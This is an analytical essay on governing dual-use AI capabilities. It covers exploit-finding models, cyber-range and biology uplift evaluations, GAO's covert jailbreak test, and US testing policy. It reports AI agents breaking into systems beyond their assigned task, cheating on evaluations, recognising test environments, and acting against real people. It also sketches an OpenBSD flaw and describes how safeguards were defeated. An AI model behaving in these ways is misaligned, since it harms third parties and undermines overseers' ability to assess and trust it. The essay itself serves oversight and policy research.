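# Governing dual-use AI capabilities: assessment, defence and responsibility

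## What a dual-use AI capability is, and who handles it at each stage

A dual-use AI capability is an ability of an AI system that people can use both to protect others and to cause serious harm. Finding flaws in software and designing proteins are standard examples. Rules for such capabilities have to specify who tests for them, who is told about them, who prepares defences, and who is responsible for the harm when someone misuses one.

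In a clear recent case, the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find previously unknown software flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They placed a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and gave the model a short instruction that amounted to "find a security flaw". The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. It either reported no flaw or produced a bug report, steps to reproduce the problem and a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that shows the flaw can do damage.

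One of the flaws had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver acknowledges the ranges of bytes that have arrived. OpenBSD's code checked that the end of each range fell inside the expected window and never checked the start. An attacker who set the start roughly 2³¹ positions away could make a subtraction overflow, so that two conditions which cannot both hold appeared to hold together. The system then wrote to an invalid address and crashed. For a maintainer, this description identifies the missing check. For an attacker, it identifies the message to send. (The maintainers have since patched the flaw.)

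According to Carlini and colleagues, the model gained this skill through general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not through specific training, and the same improvements made it better at both patching and exploiting. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. These are a company's claims about its own product, and outsiders could check few of them at the time because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details.

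Other reports have since described AI helping both defenders and attackers. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin that runs on more than 40,000 sites. It took him six hours, and he reported the flaw. In May 2026, Google announced the first known case of hackers using AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw (Rowe, 2026, *Google Reports a First*). By November, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), suspected China-linked hackers had used AI agents to take full control of a university server by exploiting a flaw in the medical-imaging tool MONAI Label, for which no patched release existed. The same month, Arghire (2026) reported in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized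 Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that attackers were using frameworks of several cooperating agents to speed up intrusions.

Attackers can also exploit the flaws that defenders discover. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google's finding that one group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more did so within seven. Google observed attacks on only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431.

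The offensive and defensive uses overlap heavily but not completely. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving defenders better access to AI, compares offensive and defensive cyber capabilities and finds that they often have similar value for both sides. Its example is automated penetration testing, a rehearsed break-in that reveals weak points. The ability to build complete attacks favours attackers more. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into the components of an attack and join them into a full chain. A maintainer can usually repair a flaw without that chain, though a working exploit proves that the repair is urgent.

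### The parties and their work

The developer trains the model. Evaluators test what it can do. They may be the developer's staff, contractors, independent researchers or public bodies. The deployer puts the model, or a product built on it, into use. Users then work with it, for beneficial or harmful purposes. Defenders are those who can reduce the harm a capability could do, such as software maintainers, security agencies and firms that supply DNA. Governments set rules and prosecute offenders, and also evaluate models and defend their own systems.

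One organisation often has several of these roles. In April 2026 Anthropic was the developer, evaluator and deployer of Mythos Preview, which it kept from general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave access to Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other launch partners, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Those users were also defenders, because they maintained the code containing the flaws. Meanwhile, Anthropic discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

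A capability passes through development (training and testing before release), deployment (from the first outside user onwards) and sometimes misuse. The work at each stage is to assess what the model can do, defend against it, and coordinate, which means getting information to people in time for them to act. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft voluntary guidance from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, is the most detailed official attempt to assign this work. It focuses on the developer, who knows most about the model's design and controls its first release, but also gives tasks to cloud companies, hosting platforms, app stores, academics and the public. The table shows a typical division of the work.

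| Stage | Assessing | Defending | Coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | The developer and outside evaluators test the model before release | The developer guards the trained parameters against theft and trains the model to refuse harmful requests | The developer alerts agencies and the maintainers of exposed systems |
| Deployment | Deployers check what their own product adds to the risk; researchers keep testing | Deployers limit access and watch for misuse; defenders use the model to repair systems | Developers, deployers and hosting platforms exchange news of weak safeguards |
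| Misuse | Investigators establish what the model contributed | Deployers cut off the offender; defenders patch and contain | Users and platforms report the event to police, incident databases and the developer |

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, disrupt this division of responsibility. Once copies circulate, the developer has almost no way to recall them, and whoever runs a copy controls whether its safeguards stay in place, even if that person wants to remove them. The stages also don't always come in order, since a thief or a dishonest employee can misuse a model that its developer has never released.

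### Two meanings of "dual-use"

Export-control law uses "dual-use" for goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 uses the term this way, according to EUR-Lex's summary, *dual use export controls*. The American definition is slightly wider. *“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR* (2013), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department bureau that licenses exports, also includes civil items that can be used for terrorism or weapons of mass destruction.

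Other rules use the term for anything that can do both good and harm. *Double-edged tech*, a brief from the European think tank CFG, cites American rules on pathogen research, under which work is dual-use if it might affect public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security. CFG also found that, as of 2024, no widely accepted multilateral control list named advanced AI. Several lists cover software for weapons development, which might indirectly apply to an AI model, but the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries, exempts software generally available to the public. The EU's AI Act does not apply the term "dual-use" to AI models.

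The chosen meaning of "dual-use" affects which uses the rules cover. The civil-and-military test is a poor fit for a gang that uses a flaw-finding model to extort money from a hospital, because the gang is neither an army nor, in the ordinary sense, a terrorist group. An army that uses the same model to secure its own payroll system is making military use of it, but few people would call that use harmful. The broader meaning suits AI capabilities better, because much of the feared harm would come from criminals and lone individuals.

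The broader meaning is difficult to apply because somebody must decide what counts as beneficial. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of robot swarms in disaster response, argues that the line between beneficial and harmful use blurs as capabilities move between humanitarian, policing, border and military settings. A system built to map floods may later support border surveillance, and people will disagree about whether that is protection or harm. This objection is strongest when a state is the user and much weaker for an attack that shuts down a hospital, because nobody disputes that such a use is harmful.

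### The definition in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 gave the broader meaning its best-known legal form. The text in the Federal Register (2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others adapt to many tasks. To fall under the order it had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), apply across a wide range of contexts, and perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

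- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- making strong cyberattacks possible on many kinds of target, by means of "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation";
- allowing a model to evade human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

Under the order's definition, a model qualified if someone could "easily" modify it to reach the stated performance. It also qualified if its developer had added safeguards to block the dangerous uses, because the definition covered what the model could do without them. The phrase "such as by" before the three examples left room for others. Despite the term "dual-use", the definition did not require a capability to have a beneficial use.

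The order also defined a dual-use foundation model but not a dual-use capability, which led to some awkward usage. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, treated "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms in its report on models with downloadable parameters. It acknowledged that others use the shorter term without the size condition, and that some foundation models display no dual-use capabilities.

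President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the reporting duties attached to it ended too. The definition remained a reference point for a while, and it is still useful to test cases against.

### Capabilities, propensities, vulnerabilities and incidents

A capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to bring it out, with the safeguards off if necessary. A propensity is what the model tends to do without being told to. Two models can be equally able to break into a server but differ in propensity, if one does so only on instruction and the other also does so whenever a break-in is the shortest way to finish an unrelated task.

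A vulnerability is a weakness in a model's safeguards. For example, a model might answer a reworded version of a request it normally refuses. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's glossary has a slightly wider term, "model flaws", which also covers other security problems in the model. The institute warns that safeguards are often brittle, and that a model trained to decline a harmful request will often comply once an adversary reframes it. In cybersecurity, "vulnerability" means a flaw in any software, so the word can be confusing when discussing a model like Mythos Preview, which finds software vulnerabilities and presumably also has vulnerabilities in its own safeguards.

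An incident is harm, or near-harm, that has actually occurred.

Distinguishing these terms is useful in practice because they call for different remedies. A developer who repairs a vulnerability does not remove the capability, so anyone who finds another way past the safeguards can still use it. A lack of recorded incidents may mean only that few people have had access so far. The Institute defines misuse risk as the combined probability and magnitude of deliberate harm, which depend on the model, attackers' motives and resources, and society's defences.

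### Four cases

Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws, closely fits the order's second example, assuming it meets the size condition. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, is harder to classify because it was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Given flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, compared with 181 times for Mythos Preview. A strict reading of the order's phrase "discovery and exploitation" would have excluded Opus 4.6, although a skilled human could have exploited the flaws it found. Both models qualify under the plain meaning of a dual-use capability, which requires only that people can use the skill for both protection and serious harm.

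Biological design tools are AI models trained mainly on genetic or protein sequences to propose new molecules. They may help a laboratory design a vaccine, but they could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, so the capability is plainly dual-use. Yet a small specialised tool would fail the order's tests of size, broad data and wide application. The person most likely to misuse it is also a trained biologist, whereas the order's weapons example concerns non-experts. The drafters evidently saw part of the problem, because they set an interim reporting threshold of 10²³ computing operations for models trained primarily on biological sequences, a thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold for other models. The AI Safety Institute left small, domain-specific models out of the scope of its guidance, while acknowledging that people can misuse them.

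A chatbot that repeats what a library holds may contribute nothing to an attack, even if the topic sounds dangerous. The Institute's guidance applies to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists, and notes that bad actors may have better tools available. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), a study of how the chatbot handles surveillance requests, arrives at a similar test of whether an answer gives a would-be attacker a meaningful advantage over information available elsewhere. Scoring answers only as "complied" or "refused" doesn't measure that advantage, and it misses answers that combine the language of refusal with usable instructions.

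Reciting a textbook page is not a dual-use capability worth governing, but chatbots usually do more than recite. They can gather scattered passages, adapt them to the user's equipment and explain why the last attempt failed. At some point this help becomes uplift, meaning that people perform a harmful task better than they could with the tools they already had. Finding that point requires experiments with real people, since it can't be determined from what is already published.

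An AI agent can cause harm without a malicious user. Suppose a company asks an agent to test the security of one machine, but the agent goes on to break into a neighbouring firm's network and delete data. The break-in is an incident, the skill behind it is a dual-use capability, and the tendency to go beyond the assigned target is a propensity. There was no misuse, because nobody intended harm, and the Institute's guidance excludes accidental harm for that reason. The order's third example does not fit well either, since it concerns evading control by deception, and this agent may have hidden nothing. A scheme built around misuse can therefore fail to cover the event, because it includes the skill at finding flaws but not the propensity that led to the damage.

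### How exact a definition should be

The cases show how loosely the term can be read, which causes problems in a reporting system. If the law requires developers to report dual-use capabilities but does not define them precisely, a developer who fears a penalty for silence will report everything, and officials will struggle to find the few reports that matter. The same developer may also hold a report back if its lawyers cannot tell whether the legal protections for reporting would cover it. Officials could therefore receive many routine results while the developer withholds a new one that fits no existing category.

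This argument rests on incentives, and the nearest evidence comes from other fields. The CyberTipline, the American hotline for child sexual abuse material, has had trouble managing the reports it receives. In software security, the monthly number of publicly catalogued flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, by Google's count. Anthropic hired contractors to check its model's bug reports by hand to avoid flooding the maintainers. When it announced Mythos Preview, the maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. Software security is overloaded even though its terms have been settled for years, so better definitions would probably reduce under-reporting more reliably than over-reporting.

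One objection to exact definitions is that a fixed list goes out of date. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its best model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, but a month later, with Mythos Preview, this was no longer true. Numerical conditions also go out of date, because as training methods improve, a smaller model can do what once took a larger one. The Institute calls parameter counts and computing power useful heuristics of limited precision. A narrow list also leaves things out from the start. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 selects its "covered frontier models" by cyber capability alone, and the Congressional Research Service notes that narrow criteria could leave gaps in coverage.

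One possible solution is to replace the list with a definition based on effects. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) proposes such a definition for AI weaponisation, independent of computing power. It would cover systems that materially reduce the skill, time or resources needed to do harm. A crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining before it could identify military targets would fall below the threshold. This definition should remain useful as technology changes, but developers must still judge what "materially" and "substantial" mean, and two honest developers could disagree.

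Executive Order 14110 combined a general test with a few named examples and instructed the Commerce Department to keep the technical conditions for reporting up to date. That structure still looks sound, because the named examples give developers certainty about the dangers already understood and the general test covers the rest. But the order did not say how high a "high level of performance" had to be, or how serious a "serious risk". A developer whose model fell in the middle of the range could in good faith have read the text as covering the model or not. Resolving that ambiguity requires agreed levels of severity, which a longer list of examples would not have provided.

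## How capabilities are assessed, and by whom

Assigning a severity level requires measurement. Assessors who test a model for dangerous skills measure at least four things: the model's raw capability, the uplift it gives its users, the strength of its safeguards (the effort it takes to get past its refusals and monitoring), and its propensity to do harm unasked.

These quantities can vary independently. A model that can complete a simulated attack on its own may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory, and a model with weak safeguards may contain no dangerous information.

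### Raw capability: a simulated network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to full control of it, which AISI estimates would take humans 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes ten attempts by Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model finished all 32 steps in three attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

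A month later AISI tested a later saved version (checkpoint) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version succeeded in six of ten attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulation centred on industrial control systems that the April version had failed to finish, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, up from two of ten in an earlier round reported by Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

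The rise from three successes in ten attempts to six does not by itself establish that the newer checkpoint is better, because ten attempts are very few. If each checkpoint's attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for three successes and about 26% to 88% for six, so the two ranges overlap widely. The completion of "Cooling Tower" is stronger evidence of improvement.

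AISI gave each attempt a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still rising at that limit, so an attacker with more money might do better. In other ways, the test was easier than a real attack on a well-defended network. The model started with access to the network, faced no active defenders, and was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. That conclusion seems right. The result is a reason for firms with poor security to make urgent repairs, but it is weak evidence about the risk to a well-run bank.

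AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long an expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but it is hard to measure by how much because the test has few tasks difficult enough to show their limits. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight token limit. AISI is now building simulations with active defences.

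High scores can also mislead when an agent cheats, because an agent that reaches the answer by a route the testers did not intend may lack the skill under test. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies such evaluations, says in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and so missed serious mistakes along the way. Testers can catch both problems by reading the full record of an agent's steps, but this is slow when a single attempt runs to millions of tokens.

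### Uplift: novices in a laboratory

To measure uplift, researchers need a comparison group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without guidance, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI models were the best from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in mid-2025, with the filters that block dangerous exchanges switched off. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

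The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four people in the AI group managed it (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%). The usual summary is the risk ratio, the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it:

risk ratio = (4/77) ÷ (5/76) ≈ 0.79

A ratio of 1 would mean no uplift. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the model cutting success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore much weaker evidence of no uplift than it would be in a trial where half the participants had succeeded.

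Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after seeing the data. It gave a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and a probability of about 85% that the AI helped at all. Some of the detailed results also favoured the AI group. In that group 68.8% succeeded at cell culture, against 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. On molecular cloning, however, the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

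The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 chatbots made a typical novice several times more likely to succeed at such tasks. It does not show how much a trained biologist would gain, or a novice who is unusually good at getting answers out of a model. The participants also did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

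The trial is also limited by its timing. The newest models in it came out in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. AISI can rerun a simulated attack whenever a new checkpoint arrives, but an eight-week trial with 153 people is out of date by publication. Officials who want uplift figures for current models will have to keep paying for such trials or accept indirect evidence.

### Safeguard strength: a covert test of four chatbots

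Hong and colleagues removed the filters to study uplift. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, instead tested whether the filters on ordinary consumer products would hold. Its report, GAO-27-108814, is dated 16 October 2026 and became public on 18 November.

In spring 2026, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. There was some resistance on all four platforms, such as refusals or account suspensions, but the investigators got past it and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO judged the plans they assembled to be largely viable, and withheld its prompts and methods. Homeland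 Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

One success per platform is enough to show that a persistent person could defeat these safeguards within a day, but not to rank the companies. GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between platforms.

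GAO did not measure uplift either. Its investigators combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience, and no second team attempted the same plans without a chatbot. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details in the plans had come from, and GAO referred it to the methodology. The question was fair because a detail that any search engine returns adds nothing to the danger. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the audit, took the report as proof that the threat "is no longer theoretical". That is correct about safeguards, but it goes beyond the evidence if it refers to how much the chatbots raise the chance of an attack.

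The twelve-hour figure also applies to only one kind of attacker. GAO noted that the time would vary with the topic and the user's experience. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These are inputs that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. If one skilled team can automate the work and share the result, the hours it spent don't indicate how much effort the next person needs. The figure matters even less for open-weight models, because anyone with a copy of the model can retrain it. AISI reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous data before training was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but might not survive further training by a user.

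### Propensity: what a model does unasked

In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

OpenAI's account of the same model is more favourable. In its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests, OpenAI describes a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also describes Astra as less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions.

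Both findings can be true, because a propensity is an average over situations and the two organisations averaged over different ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 tasks in every hundred are ordinary and the other tempts the model to save effort by breaking into somebody else's system. A new model misbehaves on 1% of ordinary tasks, down from 2%, but breaks in on 30% of tempting tasks, up from 5%. The overall rate of misbehaviour falls from about 2.0% to 1.3%, even though the model is six times as likely to break in when tempted. A company that wants a coding assistant may care most about the overall rate. An agency worried about attacks should look at the tempting cases, which AISI studies. But AISI's rate comes from a simulation built to offer the temptation, so it does not predict how often break-ins will happen in daily use.

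A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and OpenAI's system card lists this as a limit of its results. In April 2026 AISI found that an agent placed in a sealed test environment could identify the institute by name, infer who was operating it, and reconstruct part of the institute's recent research.

Findings about propensity also become outdated quickly. When AISI published its first trends report in December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. By the following summer, AISI was investigating agents that had acted against real people and organisations during one of its tests.

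### Four kinds of assessor

The disagreement over Astra was between a developer and a government institute. Who does the testing affects what they can find, so the table compares four kinds of assessor.

| Assessor | Access to the model | Expertise | Secret knowledge | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete, including unreleased versions and records of internal use | Deepest on the model, uneven on weapons and crime | Its own trade secrets, few state secrets | It sells the model |
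| Contracted evaluator | Whatever the client grants | Specialised, often in security | Usually what the client shares | The client pays and can end the contract |
| Government institute | By agreement, often before release | Depends on budget and hiring | Can draw on classified information | Political pressure; the state also wants to use the model |
| Independent researcher | Usually the version on sale | Often deep in one subject | Usually none | Funders, and the need to keep access |

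Developers have access that no outsider can match. Only OpenAI, for example, could have run 54,000 of its internal tasks. Developers also have the most to lose from a bad result. In an overview of generative AI, GAO concluded that their incentives mainly favour improving performance over addressing security problems such as malicious use. This does not make their findings false, and Anthropic did publish alarming results about Mythos Preview, although a company may also gain from a reputation for powerful models. A developer's admission deserves more weight than its reassurance, at least until someone else has repeated the test.

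Contracted evaluators bring outside skill and can report unwelcome news. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case its contractor Irregular had uncovered. But OpenAI, rather than Irregular, published the finding. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted the use of outside evaluation firms, and the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit these firms' access and do without their evaluations. With limited access, even an honest evaluator may miss something important.

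Independent researchers choose their own questions, as Hong and colleagues did, and can publish a result that pleases neither side. Their independence is also a matter of degree. Two of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI companies) and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The researchers state that the funders had no authority over design or implementation. The trial was also registered in advance and its samples were judged blind, which makes interference with the main result unlikely.

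GAO does not fit neatly into the table because, although it is a public body, for this test it used the consumer products as any customer would and needed no company's permission. Developers therefore could not narrow the test or prepare for it. However, the investigators had only a customer's access, so they could not examine unreleased models or the monitoring behind the refusals.

The strongest reason to involve the state is that assessment can require secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, an assessor has to know which details are hard to work out, and governments classify many of them. Some of the systems on which models are tested are secret too. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an Associated Press story published by KIRO 7, cites an anonymous official's account of an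 exercise in which Anthropic and US intelligence agencies used a Mythos model to find flaws in highly sensitive government systems. An independent researcher could not have run that test, and outsiders cannot check the official's account of it.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 to give US security agencies a central role in such testing. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), combines measures to protect computer systems with a voluntary scheme for assessing new models.

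The order set short deadlines for its protective measures. Within 30 days, security agencies had to prioritise defending military and civilian government networks. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The order also calls for more cybersecurity hiring and directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, though it creates no new offence. It provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that this leaves unclear how the clearinghouse and help for states and local authorities will be funded.

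Section 3 sets up the assessment scheme. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to design it, in consultation with White House officials and the Commerce Department. It works as follows:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities, and fix a threshold on it.
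2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development reaches the threshold. If it does, the model is a "covered frontier model". The decision lies with the Director of the NSA, who consults other officials.
3. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The order provides for confidentiality and for the protection of intellectual property.
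4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access in order to strengthen critical infrastructure. The order gives no criteria for choosing them.

The 30 days come before release to trusted partners. The order sets no waiting period before public release, and it states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance. It also does not specify what happens if the NSA finds that a model is extremely dangerous. The agencies could warn the developer, fix their own systems and hope for cooperation. However, the government has other means of pressure. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so developers may feel that they are not entirely free to decline an invitation from the NSA.

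The benchmark covers only cybersecurity and measures only one of the four quantities, raw capability. A model would not qualify for helping novices in a laboratory or for attacking neighbouring systems unasked. The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also warns that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

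The threshold is not public. The order does not define it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised the voluntary framework in August without releasing it.

### The NSA as author and judge of the standard

Mingyan Liu makes the most developed criticism of this arrangement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She objects that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch technical errors. If the benchmark omits an important kind of attack, the agency that omitted it will also certify that a model falls below the threshold.

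The order's wording supports most of this objection, though three departments develop the benchmark jointly, so the NSA does not write it alone. The sentence that gives the Director the final say comes right after the instruction to determine the threshold, and it appears to cover the threshold as well as the individual decisions. The Director need only consult the other officials.

The NSA has a further conflict of interest, which Liu's argument does not depend on. Three days after the order, the President issued a memorandum directing the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. The NSA is therefore likely to use the models it assesses. An agency that wants a powerful model for its own work might examine it very thoroughly, but might also be reluctant to publicise what the model can do.

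Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These non-profit laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, work for the government under long-term agreements. They have secure buildings and cleared staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision, as it does in FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services. Liu concedes that adding another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already hold defence contracts.

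The proposal would deal well with technical errors but less well with institutional pressure. The centres she names are independent of the developers, but they already work for the agencies that run the benchmark, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. A laboratory that relies on the department for contracts may point out a faulty test but hesitate to say that the department's threshold is wrong. Publishing an unclassified summary of each assessment would complement the proposal, because people outside the defence establishment could then notice if something was missing.

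There are reasonable arguments for keeping test tasks and the flaws they uncover secret. If developers know the test questions, their models may learn the answers in training, which makes the scores meaningless. A published threshold would help criminals identify which models are worth stealing or jailbreaking. A test against real government systems produces a list of flaws that nobody should publish before they are fixed. The case for hiding the general method, the limits of the tests or the number of models assessed is weaker. AISI published the number of steps each model completed and the weaknesses of its own simulation without giving anyone instructions for an attack.

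According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, the executive order is a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May. He rejected that draft hours before the signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Sacks and others have warned that overzealous testing, whoever runs it, could slow deployment and hinder innovation.

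Delay can also hurt defenders, because the trusted partners waiting for a model include the firms that would use it to repair critical systems. AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. On that estimate, a full 30-day review would take up between a seventh and a quarter of the time defenders have before similar skills are available to anyone. That is a substantial loss, though perhaps justified if the review finds flaws that the government can fix in the meantime. An independent assessor would add little further delay by working alongside the NSA during the same 30 days, but considerably more by starting only after the NSA had finished.

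### The condition of CAISSI

The United States already had a civilian body for this work, the Commerce Department's testing centre. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported at the time that the centre's main tasks stayed much the same: evaluating models, developing voluntary standards and acting as the industry's point of contact in government. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

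In November 2026 the Associated Press described CAISSI as a small and unsettled organisation. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the administration hired a director and removed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. Since then the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISSI's parent body, has also served as its acting director.

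The centre has largely stopped publishing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to halt its public model assessments while the government implemented the new order. The centre continued to test models internally. At least one result came out later. AISI's website lists a joint assessment with the American centre, from around July, of the cyber skills of the open-weight model Kimi K3. In August members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

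Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so this claim is less certain than the facts about its funding and leadership. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings in deference to the industry. Others hope that closeness to the President will give the centre more influence and perhaps more funding. Both could happen, and a better-funded centre that could not publish its findings would help the government but not outsiders who want to check a developer's claims.

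OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might want this because it prefers a familiar civilian tester to the NSA, and it might also gain from an official endorsement. Whatever the motive, the centre's $10 million budget limits its work, which has to cover cyber, biological and other risks across several developers whose models can change markedly between checkpoints.

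## Proposals for standard terms and severity levels

A testing centre with a small budget could do more if every developer described its results in the same terms. The largest developers each define danger levels for their own decisions, so an official who receives reports from several of them has no agreed way to tell which report is most urgent.

### Each developer's own scale

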